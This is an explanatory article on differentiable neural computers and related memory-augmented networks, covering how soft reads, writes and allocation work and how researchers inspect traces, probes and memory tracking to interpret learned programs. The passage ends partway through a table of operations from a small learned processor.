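# Differentiable neural computers and learned programs: how to find out what they ran, and why it is hard to verify

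## How a neural network runs a program over memory

A differentiable neural computer (DNC) is a neural network with an external memory, which is a table of numbers that the network reads and writes while it works. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. The procedure that the network then follows over the memory is a by-product of this training, not a program that someone wrote. The design came from Google DeepMind. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) described a first version, the neural Turing machine (NTM), and *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the DNC.

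A computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, so it can apply the same procedure to different data by changing only the address. An ordinary neural network mixes storage and computation in the same parameters and activations. It cannot allocate more memory when a task needs it, and it has trouble learning a procedure that doesn't depend on the particular values it works on. The DeepMind group therefore wanted a system that separated program from data, as a computer does, but that gradient descent could still train.

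Both machines have a *controller*, which is the neural network, and a *memory matrix*, whose N rows are the memory locations. At each time step, the controller takes in the current input and whatever the machine read from memory on the previous step, then outputs numbers that determine where to write, what to write and where to read. Over many steps, this amounts to a kind of program. *Soft program* is a better name for it, because each choice is a weighted average over the options rather than a single pick.

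### A read is an average

A digital computer reads one address. An NTM reads every location at once, each to a different degree. The degrees form a *weighting*: one non-negative number w(i) for each location i, with a sum of at most one (exactly one in the NTM). If M(i) stands for the row of numbers at location i, the read returns

r = w(1)·M(1) + w(2)·M(2) + … + w(N)·M(N)

and r, the read vector, goes back to the controller.

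Suppose a memory has three locations, which hold the numbers 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. A read with the weighting (0.9, 0.1, 0) returns 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.26. The machine read mostly from the first location, but the rest of the computation uses 0.26, which no location holds. It would therefore be slightly false to record that the machine read location 1.

The blur is there so that gradient descent can train the network. Gradient descent computes how the error would change if each parameter moved by a tiny amount, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the right answer in the example was 0.8, the content of location 2. A machine that makes a hard choice reads only the location with the largest weight, location 1, and returns 0.2. If the weighting shifts slightly to (0.89, 0.11, 0), the machine still returns 0.2. The error doesn't change,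 so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that location 2 would have been better. If the weighting keeps shifting toward location 2, the choice eventually flips and the output jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, but the gradient is undefined at the jump.

With the average, the same nudge moves the read from 0.26 to 0.266. This change is small but in the right direction, so training can use the gradient to adjust the parameters that set the weighting. Choosing among operations, such as add or multiply, poses the same problem, and averaging works there too.

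One other way to train a machine through a hard choice is to have it pick at random and learn from a reward. Graves and colleagues did this in 2016 for the moves in a block puzzle, but they kept access to the memory soft.

### A write erases, then adds

A write uses a weighting too, along with two vectors from the controller: an erase vector e, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and a write vector v, which holds the new content. Every location changes according to

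M(i) ← M(i)·(1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·v

with the multiplication done entry by entry. Only a location with weight one and an erase entry of one loses its old value completely. If a location holds 0.5 and the machine writes 0.8 there with weight 0.9 and full erasure, the result is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. A trace of the old value survives. If the weighting sums to one, the missing tenth of the write has landed on other locations and altered them slightly as well.

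### Finding a location by what it holds

So far the weighting has come from nowhere. One source of it is *content lookup*. The controller puts out a key k, a vector as wide as a memory row, and a strength β. The machine compares the key with every row and turns the similarities into a weighting:

c(i) = exp(β·sim(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β·sim(k, M(j)))

Here sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The sum in the denominator runs over all locations j so that the weights add to one. A larger strength β concentrates more of the weight on the locations most similar to the key. With two locations whose similarities to the key are 0.9 and 0.5, a strength of 1 gives weights of about 0.60 and 0.40, and a strength of 10 gives about 0.98 and 0.02. An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every location gets some weight.

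A key that matches only part of a row can still put nearly all the weight on that row, and the read then returns the whole row, including the part the key lacked. So one row can hold a reference to another, which a program needs to follow links.

Some tasks need an address that doesn't depend on content. The NTM provides one by moving a weighting along the table. It blends the content weighting with the weighting from the previous step, then shifts the result by a few places. The shift is soft, so weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on moving back one place, staying put and moving forward one place spread a weighting at a single point over three. Repeated shifts would blur the focus, so the NTM then sharpens the weighting by raising each weight to a power γ of at least one and rescaling the weights to sum to one.

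According to the 2016 paper, this scheme had three problems. Nothing prevented blocks of stored data from overlapping. The machine could not free a location for reuse. It also lost track of the order of writes whenever the head jumped to a row that was not adjacent. The DNC replaces the shifting with two bookkeeping mechanisms.

### Free space and the order of writing

The first device tracks *usage*, a number u(i) between 0 and 1 for each location. Usage rises when the machine writes to a location, and it falls only when the controller releases a location after reading it:

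u(i) ← (u(i) + wʷ(i) − u(i)·wʷ(i))·ψ(i)

where wʷ is the write weighting from the step before. The factor ψ(i) says how much of location i the machine keeps. With a single read head it equals 1 − ρ·wʳ(i), where wʳ is the last read weighting and ρ is a number from the controller between 0 (keep) and 1 (release). With several read heads there is one such factor for each, multiplied together.

To find room for new data the machine sorts the locations from least to most used. Call the least used φ(1), the next φ(2), and so on. The allocation weighting a is then

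a(φ(j)) = (1 − u(φ(j)))·u(φ(1))·u(φ(2))⋯u(φ(j−1))

A location gets weight to the extent that it is free and every location ahead of it in the queue is full. With usages of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, the weights are 0.9, 0.04 and 0. They sum to 0.94, and the other 0.06 goes to no location. If every location is full, every weight is zero, and the controller must free a location before it can allocate again.

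Sorting locations by usage makes the DNC not quite differentiable everywhere. If two locations both have usage 0.5, the first in the queue gets weight 0.5 and the second gets 0.25, and a tiny change in usage can abruptly swap these weights. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when they computed gradients, because the jumps did not seem to matter for learning. They may matter more to someone who wants to prove how the trained DNC behaves when usages are nearly tied.

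The final write weighting mixes allocation with content lookup:

wʷ = s·(q·a + (1 − q)·c)

The controller outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, s and q. The value of s sets how much to write, and q sets how strongly to prefer a free location over one found by content.

The second device is a table L of *temporal links*. The entry L(i, j) is near one if the machine wrote to location i straight after location j. Keeping this table needs a running note p of where the last write went:

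L(i, j) ← (1 − wʷ(i) − wʷ(j))·L(i, j) + wʷ(i)·p(j)

p(i) ← (1 − Σⱼ wʷ(j))·p(i) + wʷ(i)

The first line fades old links to and from any location the machine has just rewritten, and adds a link to it from the location written before it. A location never links to itself. The second line then updates the note. If the last read had weighting wʳ, the product L·wʳ is a weighting on whatever the machine wrote next, and swapping the rows and columns of L gives a weighting on what it wrote before. A DNC can therefore read a list back in the order it was written, even if the entries are scattered across the table.

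A read head can therefore go backwards in time, look up by content, or go forwards. It does a mixture:

wʳ = π(1)·backward + π(2)·content + π(3)·forward

where each word stands for the weighting that the method proposes, and the three numbers π(1), π(2) and π(3), the read mode, are non-negative and sum to one.

### Soft dispatch

The read mode is a small case of something general. Give a machine an *operation bank*, a fixed list of n named operations f₁ to fₙ, and have the controller put out a *gate*, a vector of n non-negative weights g(1) to g(n) that sum to one. *Soft dispatch* means running every operation in the bank on the current input x and returning the average of their results, weighted by the gate:

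y = g(1)·f₁(x) + g(2)·f₂(x) + … + g(n)·fₙ(x)

(The DNC paper uses the word "gate" for single numbers such as s, q and ρ above. Those are switches on one mechanism and do not choose among several operations.)

A conventional processor decodes an instruction and runs one operation. Soft dispatch runs every operation in a bank each time and averages their results, using weights set by a gate. Because a read is linear in its weighting, the DNC's read is exactly such an average over three operations: a backward read, a content read and a forward read. The NTM's shift also has this form, with one operation for each permitted shift. A bank could also hold addition and comparison, and its output could then be a mixture that neither would return on its own.

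### Two questions about a trained machine

*Inspection* means finding out what such a machine did on a particular run. This is possible because the run is finite and every weighting and stored number can be recorded. *Verification* means trying to establish what the machine will do on every permitted input. Nobody will ever run most of those inputs, so recorded runs are not enough without an argument that covers the rest.

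A recorded run of a neural Turing machine (NTM) can look like a general loop even when the machine fails outside its training range. In 2014, Graves and colleagues trained an NTM to output a sequence a requested number of times and then emit an end marker. It solved the task perfectly for sequence lengths and repeat counts from one to ten, the range used in training. A recorded run with six repetitions looks like a loop, in which the machine writes the sequence to memory, reads through it six times and returns to the start after each pass. When they requested more repetitions than in training, the machine continued to copy the sequence fairly accurately, but it emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They guessed that it represented the count as a magnitude, which did not generalize beyond a fixed range.

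Inspecting the six-fold run would have produced a description of that run that was correct in every detail. The natural summary, "this machine runs a counted loop", is still false, because it is a claim about all inputs and the machine does not run a counted loop on some of them.

Both DeepMind papers inspect their trained machines in some detail, from the NTM's copying to the DNC's decoded memory contents, but neither proves anything about them. Their evidence for inputs outside the training set is test accuracy, which was, and mostly still is, the usual standard for learned programs.

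### What the two machines could do

The NTM learned to solve small problems: copying, repeated copying, recalling which item followed a given item in a list, predicting bits from running counts, and sorting vectors by priority. The baseline was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent network at the time, which keeps everything in its internal state. On the recall task, the NTM got close to zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million. Training lists had at most six items, but an NTM with a feedforward controller, which has no internal memory of its own, was still nearly perfect on lists of twelve. On bit prediction, the NTM was only slightly better than the LSTM and never quite matched the best possible predictor.

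The DNC was also tested on harder tasks. One network trained on all twenty kinds of question in bAbI, a set of synthetic reading puzzles, had a mean error of 3.8%, against 7.5% for the best earlier system trained the same way. Other networks trained on random graphs and then, with no further training, answered questions about a map of the London Underground. They followed seven-step routes correctly 98.8% of the time but found four-step shortest paths only 55.3% of the time. On an invented family tree, accuracy for four-step relations was 81.8%. The best LSTM tested failed the first lesson of the easiest graph task, with 37% accuracy after almost two million examples. Only the DNC completed all the lessons in a block-moving puzzle.

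Every DNC experiment except bAbI relied on a curriculum that began with easy cases, and Graves and colleagues called this essential. Memories of up to 512 locations were enough for these experiments, but the group expected real data to need thousands or millions. The DNC could use locations added after training without being retrained, which looked promising for larger uses.

A network that finds the shortest path 55.3% of the time falls short of a shortest-path algorithm, even if its memory looks orderly. The 98.8% score is harder to interpret, because it might come from a correct procedure that occasionally makes blurred reads or from a procedure that is wrong on a rare kind of input.

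### Attention, and memories made of parameters

The field did not scale up the DNC. It went to transformers, the networks behind current language models, which had become the standard for sequence modelling by the time of Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*. A transformer's central operation is nonetheless a close relative of the soft read. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the network computes a key and a value. To process the current token it computes a query q, compares it with the keys k(j) of that token and all earlier ones, and returns an average of the values v(j) in which each value has the weight

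exp(q·k(j)/√d) / Σₗ exp(q·k(l)/√d)

where d is the width of the vectors and l runs over the same tokens as j. This is content lookup with a scaled dot product in place of cosine similarity, and with a separate key and value in each location. What has gone is the write head. A transformer appends one entry per token and never erases or overwrites, so nothing corresponds to usage or release.

Appending everything takes a lot of computation, since every new token has to be compared with a growing store. Linear attention, a family of designs that needs less computation, adds all the pairs of keys and values into a single matrix of fixed size, so no pair has its own location. For example, a memory can store the value 0.2 under the key (1, 0) and the value 0.8 under the key (0.6, 0.8) by multiplying each key by its value and summing the results, which gives (0.68, 0.64). Reading takes the dot product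 of the memory with a key. The first key returns 0.68 instead of 0.2 because the two keys overlap, which makes the stored values interfere.

Titans, a Google Research design from January 2025, goes a step further and makes the memory a small neural network whose parameters change while the system is in use. For each token it computes a key k and a value v and measures how badly the memory network 𝓜 currently maps one to the other:

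loss = |𝓜(k) − v|²

It then takes one step of gradient descent on the memory's own parameters:

S ← η·S − θ·∇loss

𝓜 ← (1 − α)·𝓜 + S

∇loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to those parameters. S is a running total of recent updates, so a surprising token continues to influence later updates. Three numbers that depend on the input control the process: η sets how long past surprise lingers, θ sets how strongly the new token counts, and α sets how much the memory forgets. To read from memory, the model runs a query through 𝓜 without updating it. There are therefore two training processes, one inside the other. The outer one happens beforehand and fixes how to compute the keys, values and three numbers, while the inner one continues for as long as text arrives.

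Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans models of up to 760 million parameters could handle contexts of more than two million tokens and did better than transformers with the same context window. Outsiders had trouble checking this because the paper left design choices underspecified and there was no published code. These gaps prompted a reimplementation, *Titans Revisited* (2025).

Several successors followed. *Memoir* (2026) places Titans after Test-Time Training layers, which had already replaced a fixed state with a model that learns during use, and before variants such as ATLAS. *Nested Learning* (2025) presents HOPE, a model that learns its own update rule along with everything else. In *MoNe* (2026), the memory's parameters change as the model reads each segment of a document, then stay fixed while it answers questions. In *ParaTTT* (2026), the changeable part of the parameters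 resets to zero at the start of each sequence. The last two designs make a run easier to inspect because they fix when the memory can change and what it starts from.

It is uncertain how well such a memory holds particular facts. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tests a very small Titans model on 10 to 50 facts. The model stored all of them, in the sense that its training loss converged, but it completed only 0 to 40% of them on demand and got 45 to 85% right when it could choose among given answers. This is weak evidence about Titans at full scale, because the model was so small and the paper promotes a rival design with discrete addresses, which scored 100% throughout. Still, the two-key example above would lead one to expect this gap between storing and retrieving.

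Pan and Behrouz (2026) made a more careful measurement in *Titan-Llama*. They fitted memories of this kind to only the first four layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In those layers, recent tokens keep ordinary attention, and older ones are stored only in the memory's parameters. Each of these layers outputs λ times the memory's result plus (1 − λ) times the result of attention over recent tokens, with λ learned. At 32,000 tokens, both the converted model and the original retrieved a hidden pass-key every time. When they had to answer several queries about one text of that length, the converted model scored 34.5% and the original 83.5%. The converted model had been trained only on lengths up to 16,000 tokens, where the scores were 70.5% and 94%. Pan and Behrouz note that the method does not guarantee lossless compression.

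### One state for everything

The newest work to claim the DNC as an ancestor goes the opposite way on the question of separate parts. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, a project of Meta AI and the Saudi university KAUST, propose to fold computation, memory and input and output into a single learned state h. At each step

h ← F(h, x, u)

where x is the current screen image, u is the user's action and F is a neural network. A second network then produces the next screen image from h. No table and no list of operations sits anywhere inside. The prototypes are video generators trained on recordings of computer terminals and desktops, and they predict what the screen will show next.

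The prototype built by Zhuge and colleagues renders terminals quite well but calculates badly. It correctly answered 4% of 100 simple arithmetic problems posed through the terminal. OpenAI's video model Sora 2 got 71% right, and the group could only guess why. More explicit prompts raised the prototype's score to 83%, but Zhuge and colleagues don't count this as arithmetic, because a prompt can contain the answer, so that the model only has to draw it. They conclude that stable reuse of learned routines, symbolic reliability and runtime governance (control over what may change a running system and when) remain unresolved.

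One proposal for future machines of this type is that ordinary use should leave a machine's behaviour unchanged, any change should come through an explicit update, and people should be able to replay, compare and roll back the evidence of both. These requirements are sensible. A DNC with fixed parameters already meets a fair part of them, whereas a machine with one undivided state has to be trained to meet them all.

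### Where addresses and operations are still visible

| Machine | Where the data sits | Can an observer see which item it read? | Named operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTM (2014) | Numbered rows | Yes, from the weightings | Shifts |
| DNC (2016) | Numbered rows | Yes, and also usage and order of writing | Backward, content and forward reads |
| Transformer attention | One key and value per token | Yes, for every attention unit in every layer | None |
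| Linear attention | One matrix | No | None |
| Titans (2025) | Parameters of a small network, plus a window of attention | Only within the window | None |
| Neural Computers (2026) | One learned state | No | None |

In a transformer, an attention weight identifies a token's position exactly, but beyond the first layer it is hard to tell what the vector stored there represents, because it already includes information from other positions. In Titans, an observer can record α and θ at every step to learn how strongly the memory forgot and how strongly it wrote. The observer can't assign a write to a particular location, because every update can change every parameter.

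Even a DNC's memory table shows only part of its computation. The named operations only access memory. The controller, an ordinary neural network with no labels on its parts, processes the numbers after they are read, for example by adding them, comparing them, or deciding that a path is complete. A recurrent controller also has a private memory, where data can sit without ever passing through the table. Graves and colleagues noted in 2014 that feedforward controllers often make a machine's operation more transparent, because the pattern of reads and writes is usually easier to interpret than a recurrent network's internal state. They also noted that with one read head, such a controller can transform only one stored vector per step, so any operation that combines two needs more heads.

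## Recording a run and reading the record

To inspect a run, an observer needs a *trace*, a step-by-step record of the gates, weightings, memory contents and internal state. A trace is easy to get because the machine is an ordinary computer program, and the observer only has to save these values as the program computes them. Choosing which values to examine for a given question takes more care.

| Signal | Question it answers |
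|---|---|
| Input and output | What had arrived by this step, and what came out? |
| Write weighting | Which rows did this step change, and how strongly? |
| Write gate s, allocation gate q | Did the machine write at all, and to a free row or to one it found by content? |
| Erase vector e, write (or "add") vector v | What did the write remove, and what did it put there? |
| Free gates ρ, usage u | Which rows count as available? |
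| Read weightings | Which rows contributed to the value read? |
| Read modes π | Did the head get there by content or by following links? |
| Keys k, strengths β | What did a lookup search for, and how narrowly? |
| Temporal links L | In what order did the machine write the rows? |
| Memory matrix M | What did each row hold after the write? |
| Operation gate g | How much did each operation in the bank contribute? |
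| Controller state | What did the machine carry along outside the table? |

An NTM does not track usage or links. Its trace instead contains each head's shift weights and sharpening power, and the share of the previous weighting that the head kept.

A full trace is large. At every step, a DNC with 256 locations, rows 64 numbers wide and four read heads has 16,384 numbers in its memory matrix and 65,536 in its link table. Nearly all of these are redundant, because in the 2016 design of Graves and colleagues the controller controls the memory through a single vector, which has 471 entries for a machine of this size. The update equations determine the memory's state from its starting state and these vectors. An observer can therefore save the controller's output and state and recompute the memory later.

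### Four steps of a log

The following log is an invented example for a DNC with three memory locations and one read head, whose task is to store two numbers and return them in order. Each memory row also holds a tag for content lookup, which the log omits. The log also omits the reads in steps 1 and 2 because they are not relevant here. Usage is measured just before each step's write.

| Step | Input | Free gate | Usage | Write weighting | Data in rows after the write | Read mode | Read weighting | Value read |
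|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0, 0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.20, 0.72, 0 | – | – | – |
| 3 | recall | 0 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.72, 0 | content | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 4 | recall | 1 | 0.06, 0.86, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.72, 0 | forward | 0, 0.85, 0 | 0.61 |

At step 1 every row is free, and the machine writes 0.2 into row 1 with full weight.

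At step 2, row 1 has usage 1, so the allocation rule selects row 2 instead. The write gate is only 0.9, so row 2 receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the temporal link from row 1 to row 2 is also 0.9.

At step 3 the machine writes nothing and looks up the tag of the first item. Row 1 gets a weight of 0.94 and row 2 gets 0.04, so the value read is 0.94 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.72 = 0.22.

At step 4 the read head follows the link forward. It had weight 0.94 on row 1 and the link has strength 0.9, so row 2 gets 0.94 × 0.9 = 0.85 and no row gets the remaining 0.15. The value read is 0.61, but the right answer was 0.8. The free gate is now 1, which releases row 1, the row the head read at step 3, and its usage falls to 0.06. The data column hasn't changed, so row 1 still holds 0.20.

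"It stored two numbers, read them back in order and freed the first" is a fair summary of this log, but many people would stop there and miss two details. The second number came back as 0.61, a loss that won't affect the test score if the task only requires telling high numbers from low ones. One row also counts as free but still has its old contents. Both things also happen in real DNCs.

### Reading an algorithm off the head movements

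Graves and colleagues inferred a whole algorithm from such a record in 2014. They trained an NTM to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors. The machine receives the vectors one at a time, then a delimiter, and must then output the sequence with no further input. For one test sequence, they plotted the vectors added to memory, the vectors read from it, and the read and write weightings over time.

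Each weighting put nearly all its weight on a single location, and that location moved along by one at every step. The reads visited the same locations as the writes, in the same order, and the vectors read matched the vectors added. From this the group inferred a program:

1. Move the head to a start location.
2. Until the delimiter arrives, write each input at the head's location and advance the head by one.
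3. Return the head to the start location.
4. Read the head's location, output the result, advance by one, and repeat.

The return to the start uses content lookup and the advances use shifts. A human programmer would write much the same program in a low-level language.

The evidence for this program is fairly good. The program accounts for the weightings in the plot, and it implies that the machine should copy sequences longer than any in training, as long as they fit in its 128 locations. The machine did copy sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes, while an LSTM's copies degraded quickly beyond 20.

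At length 120 there were a few more scattered errors, and at one point the machine output the same vector twice, so every later vector came out one step late. The output still looks like a good copy, but the loss was high because it compares outputs with targets position by position, and two random eight-bit vectors agree on only half their bits on average. If the slip came at vector 60, it alone would make about 240 of the 960 bits wrong.

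The published plots of this run show outputs and targets but no weightings, so we can only guess at the cause. A read head that failed to advance once would produce exactly this pattern. A write head that failed to advance would have caused a different error, because it would have overwritten a vector and lost it. The inferred program advances by exactly one, but the machine does this with a soft shift followed by sharpening, and copying 120 vectors takes well over two hundred of these steps in a row.

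In the 2014 recall task, the query is one item from a list and the answer is the next item. The read weightings show the head jumping straight to the correct item with no visible search. A record of the weightings alone would not explain the jump, but the write vectors and lookup keys do. Whenever a delimiter between items arrived, the machine wrote an extra vector, different each time, and after the query its lookup key matched the extra vector for the queried item. Graves and colleagues concluded that the machine writes a compressed summary of each item, recomputes the summary from the query, looks it up and shifts by one.

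They also used the record to test their guess that, in the sorting task, a vector's priority determined where the machine wrote it. They fitted a linear function from the priorities to the observed write locations, and the fit was close. The machine then read the locations in increasing order. In the bit-prediction task, the record helped explain one mistake. The machine had apparently accessed the wrong row, and the two contexts involved, 01101 and 01111, differ by only one bit.

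### What the rows hold

The weightings show where the machine read and wrote, but not what the stored numbers mean. Even in the copy task, where the inputs were eight bits wide and the memory rows were twenty numbers wide, any code that the output layer could decode would have worked equally well. Training settles on one such code, which nobody knows how to read.

One remedy is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the finished machine's stored vectors to recover a known quantity. In 2016, Graves and colleagues used probes on the DNC that followed seven-step routes on the London Underground with 98.8% accuracy. The DNC receives the map as a list of triples, such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line), with each label coded as a three-digit number. They took 40,000 write vectors, paired each with the triple in the input at that step, and fitted nine logistic regressions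 (simple linear classifiers), one for each digit of the triple.

With the decoder in place, the trace of a run is quite readable. The machine wrote each connection to its own row, then stored the start station and the lines to take. While it answered, one read head went through the instructions in order by following forward links, and the other used content lookup to find the stations. The last key of this second head decoded as a station and a line with the destination blank. The row it found decoded as the complete triple, with Tottenham Court Road as the destination. (The published figure is a little tidier than the raw decoding, because it leaves out classes that were irrelevant to the episode.)

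A test that didn't rely on the decoder also supported the claim that each connection gets its own row. When the group varied the size of the memory and the size of the map, the number of rows the machine needed closely followed the number of connections.

A visualization of the shortest-path network's run suggested that it explored outwards from both the start and end stations until the two searches met. A correct implementation of that algorithm would always find a shortest path, but this network found one in only 55.3% of the test cases. The visualization therefore gives at best an outline of a procedure that often went wrong. The same caution applies to any neat explanation of how the network followed relations on the family tree, where the score was 81.8%.

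The most ambitious use of a probe was on the block puzzle, which has a three-by-three grid and up to six numbered blocks. The machine first receives several goals, each made up of a letter and a set of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". It cannot move any blocks until it receives a cue naming one of the goals. To complete a lesson in the curriculum, the machine had to satisfy 85% of the constraints on average, but no single accuracy figure summarizes its performance on the task.

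Graves and colleagues wanted to know whether the DNC's moves were already determined when it stored a goal. For each of 800 episodes, they identified the memory rows that the read heads used at the cue, took the contents of those rows as of their last write, and averaged them into one vector. A classifier trained on these vectors predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% from move frequencies alone. The move could come up to about 60 steps after the write. The researchers concluded that the DNC had written its decision to memory before acting on it, and so had learned to make a plan.

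If the 89% is the only evidence, we can conclude that the first move was recoverable from the rows, but not that the machine recovered it from there. A linear classifier probably could not work out a good move from raw constraints, so the machine had most likely done some of that work by the time it wrote the rows. But the controller might still compute the move afresh from the constraints and the board after the cue, without using the early version. To find out, someone would have to alter the rows and see whether the move changes.

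Any probe can find information that the machine never uses. If the rows store station numbers in a code from which a linear classifier can read the last digit, a similar classifier can also read whether the number is odd, because it only has to add up the evidence for five of the ten digits. A probe for oddness would then score very well, even though following a route never depends on whether a station's number is odd. Running the same probe on an untrained machine is a useful control, since that machine's rows may already carry a good deal of the input. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a quantity is absent, because the machine may store it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

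### Following an answer back to its inputs

*Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2020) offers another remedy, which is to label each row with the input that was arriving when the machine wrote it. When the machine later reads that row to produce an answer, the method credits that input, without decoding the row.

The labels only make sense if each row has one source. An ordinary DNC breaks this rule because it can write to a row it found by content, mixing new data with old. In a story with several facts about one person, it might write to the same row repeatedly. La Rosa and colleagues therefore removed content lookup from writing and made usage never fall, so that the machine keeps moving to fresh rows. They also removed the temporal links, which had slowed training and lowered performance in their tests.

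In this simplified DNC, a row counts as written at a given step if its write weight is above the average for that step. At each step of the answer, the rows with the largest read weights count as read, up to a fixed number per head. The score of a passage P in the input is then

score(P) = Σ (number of top-read rows that the machine wrote during P)

where the sum runs over the steps of the answer and over the read heads.

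They first tried this on a maze where the right explanation is known. An agent walks down a corridor of 25 cells, each showing a symbol, and a number at the start indicates which cell's symbol gives the correct turn at the junction at the end. In trained agents, the memory row from that cell was usually among the two most-read rows at the junction. The agreement varied between training runs but was never below 60%.

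The harder test was the Story Cloze Test, in which the model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. The simplified DNC chose correctly 72.1% of the time, the same as the baseline. With the controller's direct contribution to the output set to zero, it still scored 68.8%, so it was using its memory to choose. La Rosa and colleagues then gave it only the top-ranked sentence of each story. It picked the same ending as with the full story 63.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a random sentence and 53.6% for the lowest-ranked one.

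The ranking therefore carries some information, but a top-ranked sentence fails to reproduce the answer in more than a third of cases, and a random guess would reproduce it in about half. La Rosa and colleagues' term for these sentences, "prime implicants", is too strong, because it means minimal pieces of input that suffice to fix the answer.

In one of their examples, Neil takes a ferry to Sicily, and the last sentence of the story describes the island as breathtakingly beautiful. The machine correctly picks the ending in which he enjoyed Sicily. Tracking gives 87.2% of the credit to the ferry sentence and 12.7% to the sentence about beauty, which most people would cite as the reason. Both endings mention Sicily, so the machine's heavy reading of the ferry sentence may have little to do with why it chose one over the other.

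The result also depends on how many rows count as read. On the development set, the top sentence alone reproduced 75.6% of the answers when one row counted per step, and 71.1% when 25 did. When every row above the median counted, it reproduced 40.0%, fewer than the bottom sentence did. The ranking still reflects something learned, because in an untrained network the top and bottom sentences did about equally well, at 56.0% and 55.4%.

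*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that develops the method further, describes its weaknesses. The output layer receives both the controller's direct output and the rows read from memory, so in some cases it may ignore the memory, and the tracker will still report a ranking. Credit for single words is also unreliable. It tends to shift to later steps, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence, because the recurrent controller's state still contains the earlier words at that point. The thesis also recommends a memory large enough that the machine never has to overwrite anything, which limits the method to fairly short inputs.

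### Stale rows and blurred links

The two oddities in the four-step log come from the DNC's design, as Csordás and Schmidhuber showed in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control* (2019).

Freeing a row lowers its usage but doesn't change its contents. Allocation depends on usage, but content lookup compares the key with every row, including freed ones. Suppose a machine copies several sequences in turn and tags the first row of each to find the beginning later. When it searches for the tag of the second sequence, the old tagged row from the first matches equally well, and the read returns a blend of the two. Someone who checked only the free gates and the usage would have concluded that the first sequence was gone.

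The 2016 paper contains a trace of this kind. A DNC with ten memory locations copied ten sequences, totaling fifty vectors. The free gate was active while it read, the allocation gate was active while it wrote, and it reused the same locations. This looks like standard memory management, but the DNC failed when Csordás and Schmidhuber made the task larger, with up to 14 sequences of up to eight vectors and 16 memory locations. Its output became blurry, most obviously after about step 50. They suspect that the DNC handles small versions by using a different key for each sequence, which doesn't generalize. They couldn't confirm this because the keys and write vectors are hard to interpret.

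Their repair is to multiply each row by the same retention factor ψ that lowers its usage. In the four-step log, this would shrink row 1 from 0.20 to 0.012. Exact cosine similarity ignores a row's length, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable. The repair works because this constant dominates once a row is nearly zero. Trained free gates are usually close to 1, so rows do get that small, but the 6% of row 1 left in the log might well be too large.

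Links also fade because a write that doesn't put all its weight on one row weakens old links and adds some noise to the link table. The damage compounds with each link a read head follows. If each link passes on 0.9 of the weight, only 0.35 is left after ten links. In a DNC with repaired deallocation, Csordás and Schmidhuber found that the forward weightings rarely came near 1 and got flatter as the run went on. The read modes from the same run show that the machine hardly used these weightings and relied on content lookup, so the link table was poor evidence of how it stepped through the sequence.

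Applying the NTM's sharpening step to each forward and backward weighting reduces the damage. With a power of 3, for example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.00. Given the same input, the machine with sharpened links did use them for every block it repeated. The read modes thus showed that two machines with almost the same design were solving the same task by different procedures.

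Keys can also be misleading. A key that searches for a tag is blank everywhere else, but cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole row, including its data. A row with a tag of 1 and data of length 3 scores 1/√10 = 0.32 against a key that contains only the tag. A row with a tag of 0.5 and data of length 0.5 scores 0.71, so it ranks higher even though its tag is a worse match. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller mask the entries that the lookup should ignore.

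The machine solved the large copying task perfectly with wiped rows and sharpened links. On the bAbI reading puzzles, wiping and masking together cut the mean error from 16.9% to 9.5%. Adding sharpened links raised it to 11.0%, perhaps because those puzzles seldom require reading in order. These figures look much worse than the 3.8% that Graves and colleagues reported in 2016 because they are averages over repeated training runs, while the 3.8% came from the best of 20 networks. The average over those 20 was 16.7%. A trace of the best network may not apply to another network with the same design and training data, which may have learned to do something else.

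## Telling whether one operation ran or a blend of several

If a machine has an operation bank, its trace contains the gate at every step. Under soft dispatch, every operation with nonzero weight contributes to the result, so a program reconstructed by listing the operation with the largest weight at each step can be wrong about even a single step.

The operations in the following table come from a small learned processor that Silva described in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026). They are named after processor instructions, but they are ordinary arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

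| Operation | Formula | u = 0.6, v = 0.3 | u = 0.2, v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | u·v | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| OR | the larger of u and v | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| XOR | the difference between u and v, without its sign | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| ADD | u + v | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SUB | u − v | 0.30 | 0 |
| SHL | 2u | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| SHR | u/2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| MUL | u·v | 0.18 | 0.18 |

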